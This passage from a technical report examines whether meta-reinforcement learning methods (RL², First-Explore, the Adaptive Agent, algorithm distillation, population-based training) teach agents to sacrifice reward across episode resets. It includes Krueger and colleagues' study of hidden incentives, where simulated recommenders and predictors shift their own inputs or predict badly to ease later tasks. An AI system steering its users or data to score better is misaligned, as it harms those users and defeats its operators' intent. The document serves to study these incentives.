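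The two bandit versions provide the best evidence for the explanation. Raising one arm's payout from 0 to 0.5 can only increase the available reward, yet it cut RL²'s score by more than half. The comparison between methods is harder to interpret because First-Explore, Norman and Clune's own method, also beats RL² on the versions that don't require an initial sacrifice of reward. It must therefore have some other advantage. For instance, it uses a transformer, while RL² uses a recurrent network.

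Longer training did not seem to help. In the dark room, RL² and VariBAD settled at around zero almost immediately. HyperX approached zero gradually as its bonus shrank, even when Norman and Clune trained it for ten times as long. They also changed the objects' values so that exploring was worthwhile after more than one return instead of more than three, but this didn't help much either. First-Explore scored 4.4, and the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

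However, RL² can sometimes learn to give up reward, as Wang and colleagues' network did on the eleven-arm problem, where the trap is much weaker. The informative arm yields 0.85 less reward than a random pull. The network roughly recovers this loss if it then picks the right arm on 15% of the four remaining pulls, instead of the 10% expected by chance. A network with random weights could reach such a small improvement by chance, and training could build on it.

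RL² probably also learned to give up some reward on the bandit with a fixed payout of zero. A player who settled for the first arm with a positive average would earn roughly 80 over 100 pulls, far less than RL²'s 117.9. To reach that total, the network almost certainly had to leave decent arms to try unknown ones. Early exploration lost no reward on average in this version, so the network could learn to exploit its discoveries before exploring meant giving up reward. Whether a network learns to make that sacrifice seems to depend on how much reward exploring loses at the start of training, when the network is still bad at using what it finds.

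### Two policies and a choice made afterwards

First-Explore avoids the trap by training two policies that share every layer of a network except the last. It trains the exploit policy to maximize reward in the current episode. It trains the explore policy to produce episodes that help the exploit policy, and gives it no credit for its own reward.

In training, the explore and exploit policies alternate episodes. Each explore episode goes into a memory that both policies can use, and the exploit policy then plays an episode using that memory. If the exploit episode matches or beats the best return so far, the exploit policy learns to imitate it. If it beats that return, the explore policy also learns to imitate the preceding exploration. The exploit policy therefore always has discoveries to train on, and the explore policy is not penalised for the reward it gives up to make them.

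After training, Norman and Clune choose the number of episodes, $k$, that the system spends exploring before it exploits for the rest. They try different values of $k$ on new environments and keep the one with the highest total reward. In the dark room, the system explores for two episodes and then exploits for eight. It scores 2.0, more than the 1.78 that they calculate as the most an agent could earn by exploring perfectly for one episode and then only exploiting what it found.

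Because of this division of labour, the rewards used for the weight updates reveal only part of the credit horizon. In training, an exploratory episode gets credit only from the exploit episode that immediately follows it, and an exploit episode gets credit only from its own reward. Yet the finished system gives up reward in the first episode and still benefits from this in the tenth, because the search over $k$ compares total reward over the whole series.

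The search selects through another outer loop, and Carlsmith expects such selection often to exert weaker pressure than gradient descent. Here, trying a few values of one setting was enough to turn two short-sighted policies into a system that sacrifices reward across many resets. This worked because the two policies already had the necessary skills.

The explore policy is still short-sighted about exploration. Norman and Clune give the example of someone who has four days to explore a plain and starts from its centre every morning. On the first day, walking in a spiral around the centre reveals as much new ground as covering one quarter of the plain. But after the spiral, the explorer has to cross old ground on every later day, whereas covering one quarter leaves an untouched quarter for each of the next three days. Training doesn't favour covering the plain by quarters, because it credits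 the explore policy only with rewards up to the next exploit episode. Norman and Clune suggest using a weighted sum of the rewards from all later exploit episodes instead, which would lengthen the policy's credit horizon.

The First-Explore paper also warns that the method could be unsafe outside simulations. Since the explore policy doesn't avoid negative rewards, penalties for dangerous actions have little effect on it. A robot chef trying a new recipe might endanger people or damage the kitchen despite being penalised for it. The paper proposes adding a separate safety penalty to the explore policy's objective. The exploratory episodes of E-RL² have the same problem, since their penalties aren't counted in the return.

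When such an agent sacrifices reward, it isn't necessarily planning ahead. The explore policy would probably give up just as much reward if no episode followed, because its reward never counted in training. An E-RL² agent would probably behave similarly if deployed for a single episode, since every trial in training began with episodes whose reward didn't count. Detecting planning requires comparing the agent's behavior with and without a later episode to come, as proposed for the side passage.

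### Telling an agent how many attempts remain

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent makes this comparison possible. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained it with RL² on a far larger scale, using a transformer as its memory. This report follows Duan and colleagues in calling each attempt at a task an "episode", which here lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and a series of attempts at the same task a "trial". Bauer, Baumli and colleagues use the two words the other way round.

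The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional world and earns reward for as long as its goal is satisfied. In one task, it must hold a black cube, but the world has none at first. A hidden rule creates one when the agent brings the right objects together, while another rule destroys objects the agent needs. The agent must experiment to find the right combination. As in RL², both memory and credit carry across the resets between attempts.

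Bauer and colleagues gave the agent one to six attempts at a task during training, and up to 13 when they tested it on 1,000 new tasks. On more than 80% of the new tasks, it scored higher on its last attempt when it had more attempts. Adding a second attempt brought the biggest improvement. On 30 other tasks, which were written by hand, the agent improved with practice about as quickly as human players.

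Like the shorter second runs in the RL² mazes, this improvement is evidence of memory, but not of a willingness to sacrifice reward for information. Bauer and colleagues tested for that separately by comparing the agent's score in the first of eight attempts with its score when it had only one attempt. The agent receives the number of remaining attempts as an input, so if it were willing to sacrifice reward, it should score lower on its first attempt when seven more are coming. The scores were almost identical.

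On this evidence, the agent's effective horizon may be no longer than a single attempt, even though its training credited actions with rewards from later attempts. Bauer and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may already be optimal for these tasks, or that the training may have failed to teach the agent to sacrifice reward. They note that the agent trained on the rewards from all attempts, not just the last, and that the discount may have made it short-sighted.

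The first explanation is plausible because exploring often doesn't reduce the reward from the current attempt in these tasks. In one of the hand-written tasks, the goal object is behind one of two doors at opposite ends of the world, and the agent has time to reach only one door. Going to a door is the best way to get the object now, and it also reveals where to go next time. An agent that optimized only for the current attempt would make the same choice as one that planned ahead. A task would need something like the side passage in the maze to distinguish the two agents.

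The test also used eight attempts, although the agent had never trained on more than six, so some of the inputs indicating a longer series may have been unfamiliar to it. Comparing one attempt with six would have avoided this. The agent's behaviour could also have changed in ways that didn't affect the reward, which the scores wouldn't show. Norman and Clune write that the agent "always maximized current episode return", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. The test found no sign that the agent gave up reward in the current episode to gain more later, but the tasks may rarely have called for it to do so.

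### Adapting beyond the trained length

The Adaptive Agent was trained with six attempts and kept improving until about the 13th. Duan and colleagues and Mikulik and colleagues tried similarly modest extensions beyond the training length.

To find out what limited the agent, Bauer and colleagues trained a smaller version on up to 24 attempts and made its memory reach four times as far back. It could then keep adapting over series of attempts that lasted more than half an hour. Increasing the number of attempts in training improved later attempts even without the longer memory. A longer memory alone didn't help, because the network had not learned to use the extra capacity. So how far back an agent can make use of its memory depends on the length of its training trials as well as on how much it can store.

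The agent's memory can also carry useful information across a reset that the agent did not choose to gather. In another experiment, a teacher that had trained further on the test tasks controlled the agent's body during the first attempt, while the agent received the usual observations. The agent then took over. It did less well than the teacher but better than an agent without this help, although it had never seen such a demonstration in training.

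Adaptation beyond the trained length is therefore evidence only of a longer memory horizon. None of the results from Stadie and colleagues, Norman and Clune, or Bauer and colleagues shows an effective horizon longer than the span over which the outer loops compared rewards. First-Explore seems to be an exception only if one ignores the search over $k$. A test for a longer effective horizon in the Adaptive Agent could offer it information that becomes useful only in the eighth attempt and that it must give up reward to get. The test would check whether the agent gives up the reward when it expects eight attempts but not when it expects six.

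There is good evidence for the opposite gap, in which the effective horizon is shorter than the credit horizon. In the bandit with a fixed payout of 0.5, RL²'s training counted the rewards from all 100 pulls, yet four of five networks behaved as if only the current pull mattered. The credit horizon limited how far ahead training could reward the network for looking, but it didn't guarantee that the network would learn to look that far.

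However, a safety designer could not rely on this gap. Norman and Clune trace it to networks that begin training unable to use what they discover. If an agent already had this ability, the same whole-trial reward might teach it to make the sacrifices that RL² failed to learn. A designer who doesn't want an agent to trade reward across a reset would need to exclude later episodes from the return and from any subsequent search over settings.

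## Algorithm distillation, learning across episodes by imitation

An agent can learn across episodes even when its return excludes later episodes. A network can also learn to learn by imitation, with no return in its training objective. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer to imitate other algorithms as they learned. The transformer then learned new tasks by trial and error with its weights frozen.

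### Copying an algorithm while it learns

The method starts with a source algorithm, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a single task from scratch. Laskin and colleagues ran one on each of many tasks and saved the whole learning history: every observation, action and reward, from the first aimless episodes to the last competent ones. They then trained the transformer to predict the source's next action from what came before. The loss is

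$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\big),$$

where $n$ runs over the tasks and $t$ over the steps of a history. $P_\theta$ is the probability that the network gives to the action $a_t$ that the source really took, given the history $h_{t-1}$ and the current observation $o_t$. If the network gave that action a probability of 0.9, the step adds about 0.1 to the loss. If it gave 0.1, the step adds 2.3.

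Each term in the loss scores the prediction of one action, regardless of whether that action was successful. Predicting a beginner's mistake therefore lowers the loss as much as predicting an expert's best move. Rewards appear only in the history that the network takes as input.

The network nevertheless learns to improve, because the source improves during each history. To predict an action from the middle of a history, the network has to infer from earlier episodes how much the source has learned and what it would do next. This requires a context that spans several episodes. Since the compute needed to run a transformer grows with the square of the context length, Laskin and colleagues trained on excerpts instead of whole histories.

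At test time the context starts empty. As the network acts in a new task, its actions and the resulting rewards fill the context, and the oldest steps drop out once the context is full. The network continues its own learning history as the source might have done.

### What the copies could do

The first test used a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. The source algorithm was UCB (upper confidence bound), which adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, larger for arms it has tried less often, and pulls the arm with the highest sum. The good arms were odd-numbered 95% of the time during training and even-numbered 95% of the time in the test. Laskin and colleagues found that both their network and RL² did well on problems like those in training. Their network did better than RL² after the switch, scoring nearly as well as UCB, so it can't simply have memorized which arms tend to be good.

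In the other environments, the agent has to find something it can't see:

- In Dark Room, the agent observes only its coordinates in a 9×9 grid and has 20 steps per episode to find a hidden goal. A harder version has a 17×17 grid and pays only once per episode.
- In Dark Key-to-Door, it has 50 steps to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. With 81 possible positions for each, there are 6,561 tasks.
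- In Watermaze, it sees a three-dimensional room as an image and has 50 steps to find a hidden platform.

For the grids, the source algorithm learned from 100 copies of the agent acting in parallel. Watermaze used a different source algorithm with 16 copies. The distilled network improved from episode to episode in every environment. On the grids it matched the final performance of RL², which had trained for a billion steps, and on Watermaze it came within 13% of RL². On Dark Key-to-Door it came close to the best possible score, although it had trained on fewer than 2,000 of the tasks. The network needed varied training tasks to improve within new ones. Networks trained on 18 tasks or fewer did not improve, and those trained on 37 to 151 improved somewhat. Those trained on 1,212 and 2,424 tasks did best.

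To find out whether the recorded learning mattered, Laskin and colleagues trained the same kind of network, with an equally long context, on recordings of agents that had already mastered their tasks. This expert distillation mostly failed, and its performance stayed flat or got worse in both Dark Rooms and in Watermaze, because the training data had no examples of an agent searching for a goal whose position it didn't know. In another test, the researchers filled the context with episodes from a half-trained agent. The expert-distilled network stayed near that agent's level, while the algorithm-distilled one kept improving until it was close to optimal.

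In tests of different context lengths on one of the grid tasks, the first signs of learning appeared when the context was about as long as one episode, so that at the start of a new episode it still held most of the previous one. Near-optimal learning needed a context of two to four episodes.

### Why the copy learns faster than the original

The distilled network needed far fewer steps than its source to learn a task, although the source ended up slightly better. Laskin and colleagues attribute the faster learning mainly to the source's parallel copies. The source learned from the pooled experience of all its copies, but the researchers saved each copy's history separately. A single history therefore shows an agent improving much faster than its own experience would allow, and the network learns to improve at that rate.

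Thinning the histories has a similar effect. Laskin and colleagues trained a source without parallel copies on 2,048 Dark Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes each, and kept only every tenth episode. The network trained on these 200-episode histories learned much faster than the source.

The network can make such jumps because it has learned what the tasks have in common. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive what a perfect predictor would do:

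$$\pi(a_t \mid x_t) = \sum_{M} P(M \mid x_t)\, P_\phi(a_t \mid x_t, M).$$

Here $x_t$ is the context, $M$ is a possible task and $\phi$ is the source algorithm. The predictor infers from the context which task it is probably in, then acts as the source would at that point in the task. If the context contains all the information the source used, this inference adds nothing and the formula reduces to the source's own rule. But if most of the source's experience is missing from the context, the network has to compensate by guessing the task. Dark Room has only 81 possible tasks, and a single visit to the goal identifies the task.

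A LessWrong post, *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper*, argues that this may be nearly all the network learned. In Dark Room, a simple rule would suffice: if an earlier episode in the context reached the goal, go back to where it ended, and otherwise wander. The post also suggests why expert distillation failed. Every expert episode ends in success, so the recordings can't teach a network to respond to failure, and it may keep walking to a goal position it remembers from training. According to the post, the results would be more convincing if a network trained on Dark Room could learn a task with keys and boxes.

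This seems a fair objection to the claim that the network contains a general reinforcement learning algorithm. It matters less for episode boundaries, because an agent needs memory that crosses a reset to return to where it found the goal in the last episode. The objection also suggests that the grid results are weak evidence about whether the agent would sacrifice reward in one episode for reward in later ones, since it has to search for the goal anyway, as in the RL² mazes.

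### The source determines what the copy gives up

Whether a distilled network gives up reward now for the sake of later episodes depends on the algorithm it imitates. The variant of UCB that Ma and colleagues used as a source for their bandit experiments makes this easy to see. It pulls each arm once and from then on picks the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_a + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_a}},$$

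where $\hat{\mu}_a$ is the arm's average reward so far and $N_a$ is the number of times it has been pulled. Suppose one arm has averaged 0.6 over nine pulls, and another paid 0.3 on its only pull. Their scores are 0.93 and 1.3, so UCB pulls the second arm, although the first looks twice as good. A network that predicts UCB's choices accurately will do the same. If each pull counts as an episode, as it does for Duan and colleagues, this network gives up reward in one episode in a way that helps it in later ones. Yet its training never credited an action with any reward, let alone with a later one.

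In the maze with the side passage, a source algorithm that scores each episode separately makes some accidental detours into the passage early on, but these become rarer as it learns. A network trained on these histories learns to reproduce the decline, so it has no tendency to give up reward to find the shortcut.

In practice the contrast is less sharp, because algorithms that maximize each episode's return usually include some deliberate randomness. The source for the grid experiments received a small bonus for keeping its actions unpredictable. Such randomness loses some reward early on but helps the source learn, and a good imitator would reproduce it.

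UCB sacrifices reward in this way without planning, since its formula has no term for the number of pulls that remain. A test that compares the agent's choices with and without later episodes to come would therefore find no difference. In the earlier two-arm problem, this version of UCB pulls each arm once and earns 0.9 on average, less than the 1.0 from always pulling the safe arm. In a longer trial where the unknown arm is bad, UCB returns to it after four or five pulls of the safe arm, even though the first pull had already shown that it was bad.

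A source that does plan could pass on its planning as well. A network that imitated the best strategy for the two-arm problem, and could tell from its input how many pulls were left, would explore with two pulls left and play safe with one. Its behaviour would show an effective horizon of two episodes, even though the consequences of its own actions never entered its training, since all the histories had been recorded in advance. A developer who checked only which of the network's rewards affected its updates would find that none did, and might wrongly conclude that its behaviour would not take account of rewards after a reset. To find the horizon, the developer would have to examine how the source was trained or designed.

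Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, provide theoretical support for the view that the copy inherits the source's behaviour. They prove that, with enough histories and a network able to represent the source, the trained transformer imitates it closely. The difference in total reward over $T$ steps is at most about

$$T^2 \sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}\,T/\delta)}{n}},$$

up to a constant and an error term for a network that cannot represent the source exactly. Here $n$ is the number of histories, $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many different algorithms the network can represent, and $\delta$ is the small probability that the bound fails. The guarantee weakens quickly for long histories. Ignoring the logarithm, doubling $T$ requires 16 times as many histories to keep the same bound. And if the source performs poorly, no number of histories will make the copy good. Lin and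 colleagues also prove that transformers can closely approximate several algorithms that explore at a cost, including versions of UCB for bandits and for tasks with many states.

In practice, though, imitators can deviate from their teacher. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on bandit tasks of 50 pulls. In one version, the model earned a reward of 1 when its choice matched UCB's and 0 otherwise. UCB's choice depends only on the record so far, so this reward needs no information about later pulls, and Chen and colleagues call it myopic. The models learned to explore, and their skill carried over to runs six times as long, but they often explored less than UCB did. Some stopped pulling an arm for good after a few low rewards, which raised their average reward but made them more likely to get stuck on a bad arm.

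A model trained in this way never gives up any of its own training reward, because it immediately gets a reward of 1 for making the exploratory pull. It gives up the bandit's payout instead. An objective can therefore be myopic in the reward it measures and still teach an agent to sacrifice some other quantity for later benefit, if the teacher that sets the reward favours such sacrifices. This resembles the case Carlsmith set aside, in which a supervisor rewards actions for their predicted later consequences.

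Laskin and colleagues' bandit result is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it might seem. They compared their network with UCB and with random choice, but not with a greedy player, which scored fairly close to the Gittins index in Duan and colleagues' experiment of the same size. A network could therefore score close to UCB while exploring considerably less. Checking this would require looking at individual choices, as Chen and colleagues did.

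Later work has focused on the training histories. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, calls their distribution the critical design variable and lists methods that filter them, reorder them or add noise. These methods are meant to make improvement easier to learn, but by the same logic they could change how much reward the network gives up.

### Predicting the best action instead

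A per-action loss can produce exploration even when no explorer provides the training examples. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a decision-pretrained transformer. It receives a set of past interactions with a task, which can be random, and a current state, and has to predict the optimal action in that state. The researchers know the optimal action because they set up the training tasks. Algorithm distillation is easily confused with this method. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) describes it as predicting optimal actions too, but it predicts the source's recorded actions, which are typically close to optimal only towards the end of the source's learning.

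This training produces exploration, even though an agent that knows the optimal action has no need to explore, because the network can't always tell which task it is in. In the two-arm problem, the unknown arm is the optimal choice in 40% of trials, so with an empty context the network's best prediction gives that arm a probability of 40%. If it then draws its action from its predictions, it will pull the unknown arm in 40% of trials and learn from the result. Its first pull, averaged over both choices, earns 0.46, less than the safe arm's 0.5. Over two pulls it earns about 1.02, slightly more than it would by always playing safe but well below the best strategy's 1.1.

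This is posterior sampling, one of the methods compared with RL² in the earlier experiments. Lee and colleagues prove that the network is equivalent to posterior sampling if it fits its training data perfectly and, for tasks with several steps, also receives its earlier actions in the episode as input. In experiments with five-armed bandits, the network did about as well as UCB and as Thompson sampling, the usual form of posterior sampling for bandits.

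The amount of exploration doesn't depend on how much the network could gain from it. If only one pull remains, the network still tries the unknown arm 40% of the time. If that arm instead pays 10 in 4% of trials, the network tries it only 4% of the time, although exploring first would raise the expected total from 1.0 to 1.28.

The same weights can produce an agent that gives up reward to learn or one that never does, depending on how the developer has the network choose actions, which is separate from training. If the network always takes its most probable action instead of sampling from its action probabilities, it will choose the safe arm every time and never learn about the other. Lee and colleagues used the most probable action when the network worked from a fixed dataset and sampled actions when it had to learn by acting.

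They also compared the method with algorithm distillation in a 10×10 version of Dark Room with goals that neither network had seen in training. When the context held random behaviour with an average total reward of 1.1, the decision-pretrained transformer earned 61.5. The algorithm-distilled network did worse because it had learned to behave somewhat better than its context rather than to act optimally straight away. The decision-pretrained transformer also learned faster when it had to gather its own data. Its advantage remained when both networks trained on data from the same source algorithm and the source's final policy supplied the actions to predict.

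Lin and colleagues describe both methods in one framework, in which the network learns to imitate the source of its action labels as far as it can from the information in its context. In algorithm distillation, the labels come from the source algorithm, so the network learns to be a poor learner if that algorithm is poor. In decision pretraining, the labels come from an expert that knows the task, while the interactions in the context can come from a poor algorithm. Predicting how such a network will treat a reset therefore requires knowing how the actions it learned to predict were chosen, as well as what data it trained on.

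### A longer memory at a fixed cost

An algorithm-distilled network cannot use anything that has dropped out of its context, which a commenter under the LessWrong post considered a fundamental weakness. Keeping one good episode in context may be enough in a small grid, but in a large and unpredictable environment the agent would keep losing observations it needs.

Recurrent algorithm distillation, which Ma and colleagues introduced in September 2026, addresses this problem with a second transformer. Whenever the record of recent steps is full, this transformer compresses it and the existing long-term memory into a fixed number of vectors. The network then continues with these vectors and the last few steps. The loss still scores individual predicted actions.

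They tested it on a bandit with an interruption. The agent makes 50 pulls, takes a series of random actions that earn nothing, then makes 50 more pulls on the same arms. All the networks trained with 50-step interruptions. A standard network with a 50-step context lost the first half and had to explore again. One with a 300-step context retained it, but did much worse when the interruption grew to 100 or 200 steps. The recurrent network matched UCB at both longer delays and needed 16% of the long-context network's computation per action. On a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it needed 7% and generally did at least as well as standard algorithm distillation.

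The source algorithm still limits what the network can achieve. In Dark Key-to-Door, the recurrent network did better than the standard one but worse than a decision-pretrained transformer, which had learned from optimal actions. Ma and colleagues attribute the worse result to their source algorithm's poor performance. They also report that training the memory is less stable. On the interrupted bandit, the recurrent network took about 60,000 updates to reach its best performance, and the long-context network overtook the short-context one after 25,000 to 30,000 updates.

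This training does connect episodes in one respect, because the second transformer learns to store information that helps it predict later actions, possibly in another episode. But this pressure applies to what the network stores, not to which actions it takes, because the actions in the training histories are fixed.

The compressed memory also makes the memory horizon harder to determine. In Dark Room, the standard network that Ma and colleagues used for comparison has a context of 80 steps, or exactly four episodes. The recurrent network keeps only the 25 most recent steps, less than two episodes, but its compressed memory has no fixed limit on how far back it can reach. To make the network forget at a reset, a developer would have to erase both the compressed memory and the recent steps.

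## Population-based training, an outer loop that undoes a one-step objective

An agent whose memory is erased at every reset can still affect later episodes if the environment keeps something the agent changed. A developer can still score each episode on its own, so that training gives an action no credit for its effect on later episodes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether such scoring keeps an agent short-sighted. With a standard learning algorithm, it almost always did. But when an outer loop copied the best learners over the worst, many learners began to give up immediate reward for more reward in later steps, even though the rewards were the same as before.

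Their main concern was content recommendation. Suppose a company judges a recommender by how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can score higher by predicting better, but also by showing articles that drive away users whose clicks are hard to predict. The second method causes what Krueger and colleagues call auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's inputs caused by its own outputs. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm leads to fewer near-collisions. The recommender's shift is unwelcome because the company wanted better predictions about its existing users, and the recommender changed who those users were.

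### Incentives that are present, revealed and pursued

In the paper's terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it does behave that way. For example, the incentive to drive users away is present whenever some users are easier to predict than others. It may be hidden from a recommender that learns only from the current click. Even a recommender to which it is revealed may not pursue it, because working out which articles drive people away can be too hard.

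A hidden incentive still exists, so changing the training method can reveal it even if the reward stays the same. Hiding an incentive also doesn't forbid the behaviour, which can still happen by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to forbidding the behaviour. For example, a recommender with an incentive to keep its users' opinions fixed would have a reason to withhold good arguments from them.

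When a learner doesn't pursue an incentive, it is hard to tell whether the incentive was hidden or the learner wasn't capable enough. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed "unit tests" so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### A game against one's past self

The main test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent's opponent is its own previous action. The reward depends on what the agent does now and what it did one step earlier:

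| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's immediate reward by 1/2, whatever it did before. It also lowers the next step's reward by 1, because that reward then comes from the top row instead of the bottom one. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −1/2. If training gave the next step's reward a weight of $w$, cooperating would be the better choice when $w$ is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so a learner passes the test if it defects.

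The agent has no memory and observes nothing. Its policy is a single number that sets the probability $p$ of cooperating. Its previous action affects it only through the reward. If each step counts as an episode, only the environment's state carries over from one episode to the next.

### Why a policy gradient learns to defect

The standard algorithm in this test was REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method. After each action, it makes that action more likely if the reward was positive and less likely if it was negative, in proportion to the size of the reward.

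One might expect this to favour cooperation after all, because agents that cooperate find themselves in the better row more often. Carlsmith was unsure about a similar case, in which an agent does better than expected because its earlier choices gave it a good start. For REINFORCE in this game, the arithmetic settles the question. Leaving the learning rate aside, cooperating shifts the policy's underlying number toward cooperation by the reward times $(1-p)$, and defecting shifts it the other way by the reward times $p$. At $p = 1/2$ the possible updates are:

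- After a cooperation, cooperating again brings no reward and no change. Defecting brings 1/2 and shifts the number by −1/4. The average is −1/8.
- After a defection, cooperating brings −1 and shifts the number by −1/2. Defecting brings −1/2 and shifts it by +1/4, since a negative reward makes defection less likely. The average is again −1/8.

The push toward defection is therefore the same in both rows. A good start adds 1 to the reward of whichever action the agent takes next, so the shifts toward cooperation and toward defection cancel on average. The average update is $-p(1-p)/2$ for any $p$, but the long-run average reward, $(p-1)/2$, rises with $p$. The algorithm thus keeps lowering the agent's long-run reward until the agent almost always defects. Carlsmith compares such algorithms to causal decision theory, which judges an action only by its effects, not by what it indicates about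 earlier choices.

### Adding a population

Population-based training runs many learners in parallel, and here each learner plays its own copy of the game. Every $T$ steps, it ranks the learners, replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The copies include both weights and settings. Krueger and colleagues ranked the learners by their reward on the last step of each $T$-step interval, and each learner still trained with REINFORCE and a discount of 0.

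The experiments used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. The learners often cooperated when populations were large and intervals were short, but almost never did without the copying.

This happened even at $T = 1$, where the outer loop, like the inner one, uses the reward of a single step. The gradient compares two actions by one learner from the same starting point, whereas the copying step compares different learners, each starting from its own last action. A learner that cooperates 90% of the time probably cooperated on the previous step, so its expected reward is −0.05, compared with −0.45 for one that cooperates 10% of the time. Ranking learners by their latest reward therefore favours the cooperators.

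Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate, until one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2, and the outer loop copies it over one of the others. On the next step, the new defector earns 1/2 and the original one earns −1/2. Krueger and colleagues write that the cycle then repeats, but their payoff table seems to imply that defection dies out after spreading to this one other learner. Both defectors have now defected on the previous step, so they each earn −1/2 while the three cooperators earn 0. With no other changes, the outer loop then replaces the defectors with copies of cooperators over the next few steps.

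Shorter intervals make cooperation more common because copying happens more often before the gradient turns every learner into a defector. Larger populations help because they are more likely to contain extreme cooperators. Each learner's starting policy came from a bell curve, so the most cooperative of 10 learners would typically start by cooperating about 82% of the time, and the most cooperative of 1,000 about 96%. At 96%, the gradient's push toward defection is about a seventh as strong as at 50%, so the learner can keep cooperating long enough for the outer loop to copy it.

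Krueger and colleagues also tried REINFORCE as the outer loop, with the sum of the last $T$ rewards as its objective. The learners cooperated only when $T$ was above 1. REINFORCE assigns credit across steps in the ordinary way. Over $T$ steps, always cooperating loses $T/2$ compared with always defecting and gains $T - 1$, because the benefit of the last cooperation arrives after the last step counted. The net gain is −1/2 for one step, 0 for two and +4 for ten. A developer who shortened the interval to discourage cooperation would succeed with REINFORCE but would get more cooperation with population-based training.

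### Cooperation without an outer loop

Q-learning can fail the test without population-based training. The algorithm estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. With a discount of 0, each estimate in this experiment was that action's average reward so far. The agent acted at random 10% of the time.

If both rows of the table were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would defect. But an agent on a cooperative streak mostly samples cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0. Defecting once then earns 1/2, which raises the average for defecting, and the agent may switch. But two defections in a row average 0 and three average −1/6, so the average for defecting soon falls and the agent goes back to cooperating. In 3 of the 5 runs that Krueger and colleagues present first, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of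 the time, and its estimates for both actions hovered around −0.07. The pattern persisted when they extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

This result depends on a special starting point. The agent started with one made-up memory of defecting twice in a row and earning −1/2, and the first row was fixed as the cooperative one. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect, and even with it, only 10 of 30 runs led to cooperation. The experiment shows that a discount of 0 can't guarantee short-sighted behaviour for every algorithm, but it is little evidence of how often Q-learning would fail in practice.

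### Making later predictions easier

The second unit test is a prediction task, without rewards or actions in the usual sense. A learner predicts two random numbers, both with an average of 0, and training penalizes its squared error, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step instead of varying randomly.

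A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now. It also removes the variance of the first number from the expected error at the next step, so the distortion reduces error in the long run if that variance is above 0.25. Ordinary gradient descent passed this test too, but learners under population-based training often failed it, again mainly in large populations. An outer loop can thus train a system whose only task is prediction to predict badly now to make its later task easier.

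Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Whenever the recommender puts an article at the top, users of the same type as the reader become more interested in that type of article. They also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much they like it. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. The researchers compared 20 recommenders trained separately with 20 under population-based training, which copied the most accurate of them every ten steps, and repeated the comparison 20 times.

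With the copying, accuracy improved faster, but the users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The simulation makes some shift inevitable, and the audience typically consisted of a single type of user within a few hundred steps. To check whether the copying had an effect apart from raising accuracy, Krueger and colleagues compared the amount of shift at equal accuracy. Population-based training produced more shift only above 60% accuracy, and less below it. They concluded that only fairly strong predictors can pick up on the incentive.

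This comparison is suggestive, but a narrower audience is also easier to predict. Accuracy is therefore partly a result of the shift, and matching runs by accuracy can't fully separate the two. The results also held only if the users started out evenly mixed and the audience changed faster than individual interests. Krueger and colleagues describe the simulation as extremely crude. It is better evidence that the effect can occur outside the unit tests than of how large it would be in a real service.

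### Moving learners between environments

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves every learner to a different copy of the environment after each step. In the game, a learner's reward then depends on what the previous occupant did. Cooperating still lowers a learner's own reward by 1/2, but it raises the next occupant's reward by 1. Since population-based training compares learners with one another, cooperating now helps a rival and makes the cooperator less likely to survive.

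An action still affects later states of the environment, but those effects no longer reach the learner that acted. In both unit tests, this reduced the undesired behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. It also made Q-learning pass in every run, because the agent's own previous action no longer affected its reward. With 10 learners and an interval of one step, however, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The paper doesn't explain this, but in so small a group, chance may sometimes spread a cooperative policy before the gradient can weaken it.

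In the recommender simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift under population-based training, and it mainly hampered learning when population-based training was absent. Krueger and colleagues had not expected context swapping to suit this case, because the audiences in the different copies grow different over time and a recommender that fits one may fit another badly. This problem does not arise in the unit tests, where every copy of the game has the same rules and the same best action. The method also assumes that the copies don't influence each other, which would be hard to arrange for a service whose users talk to one another.

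### How much an outer loop can select

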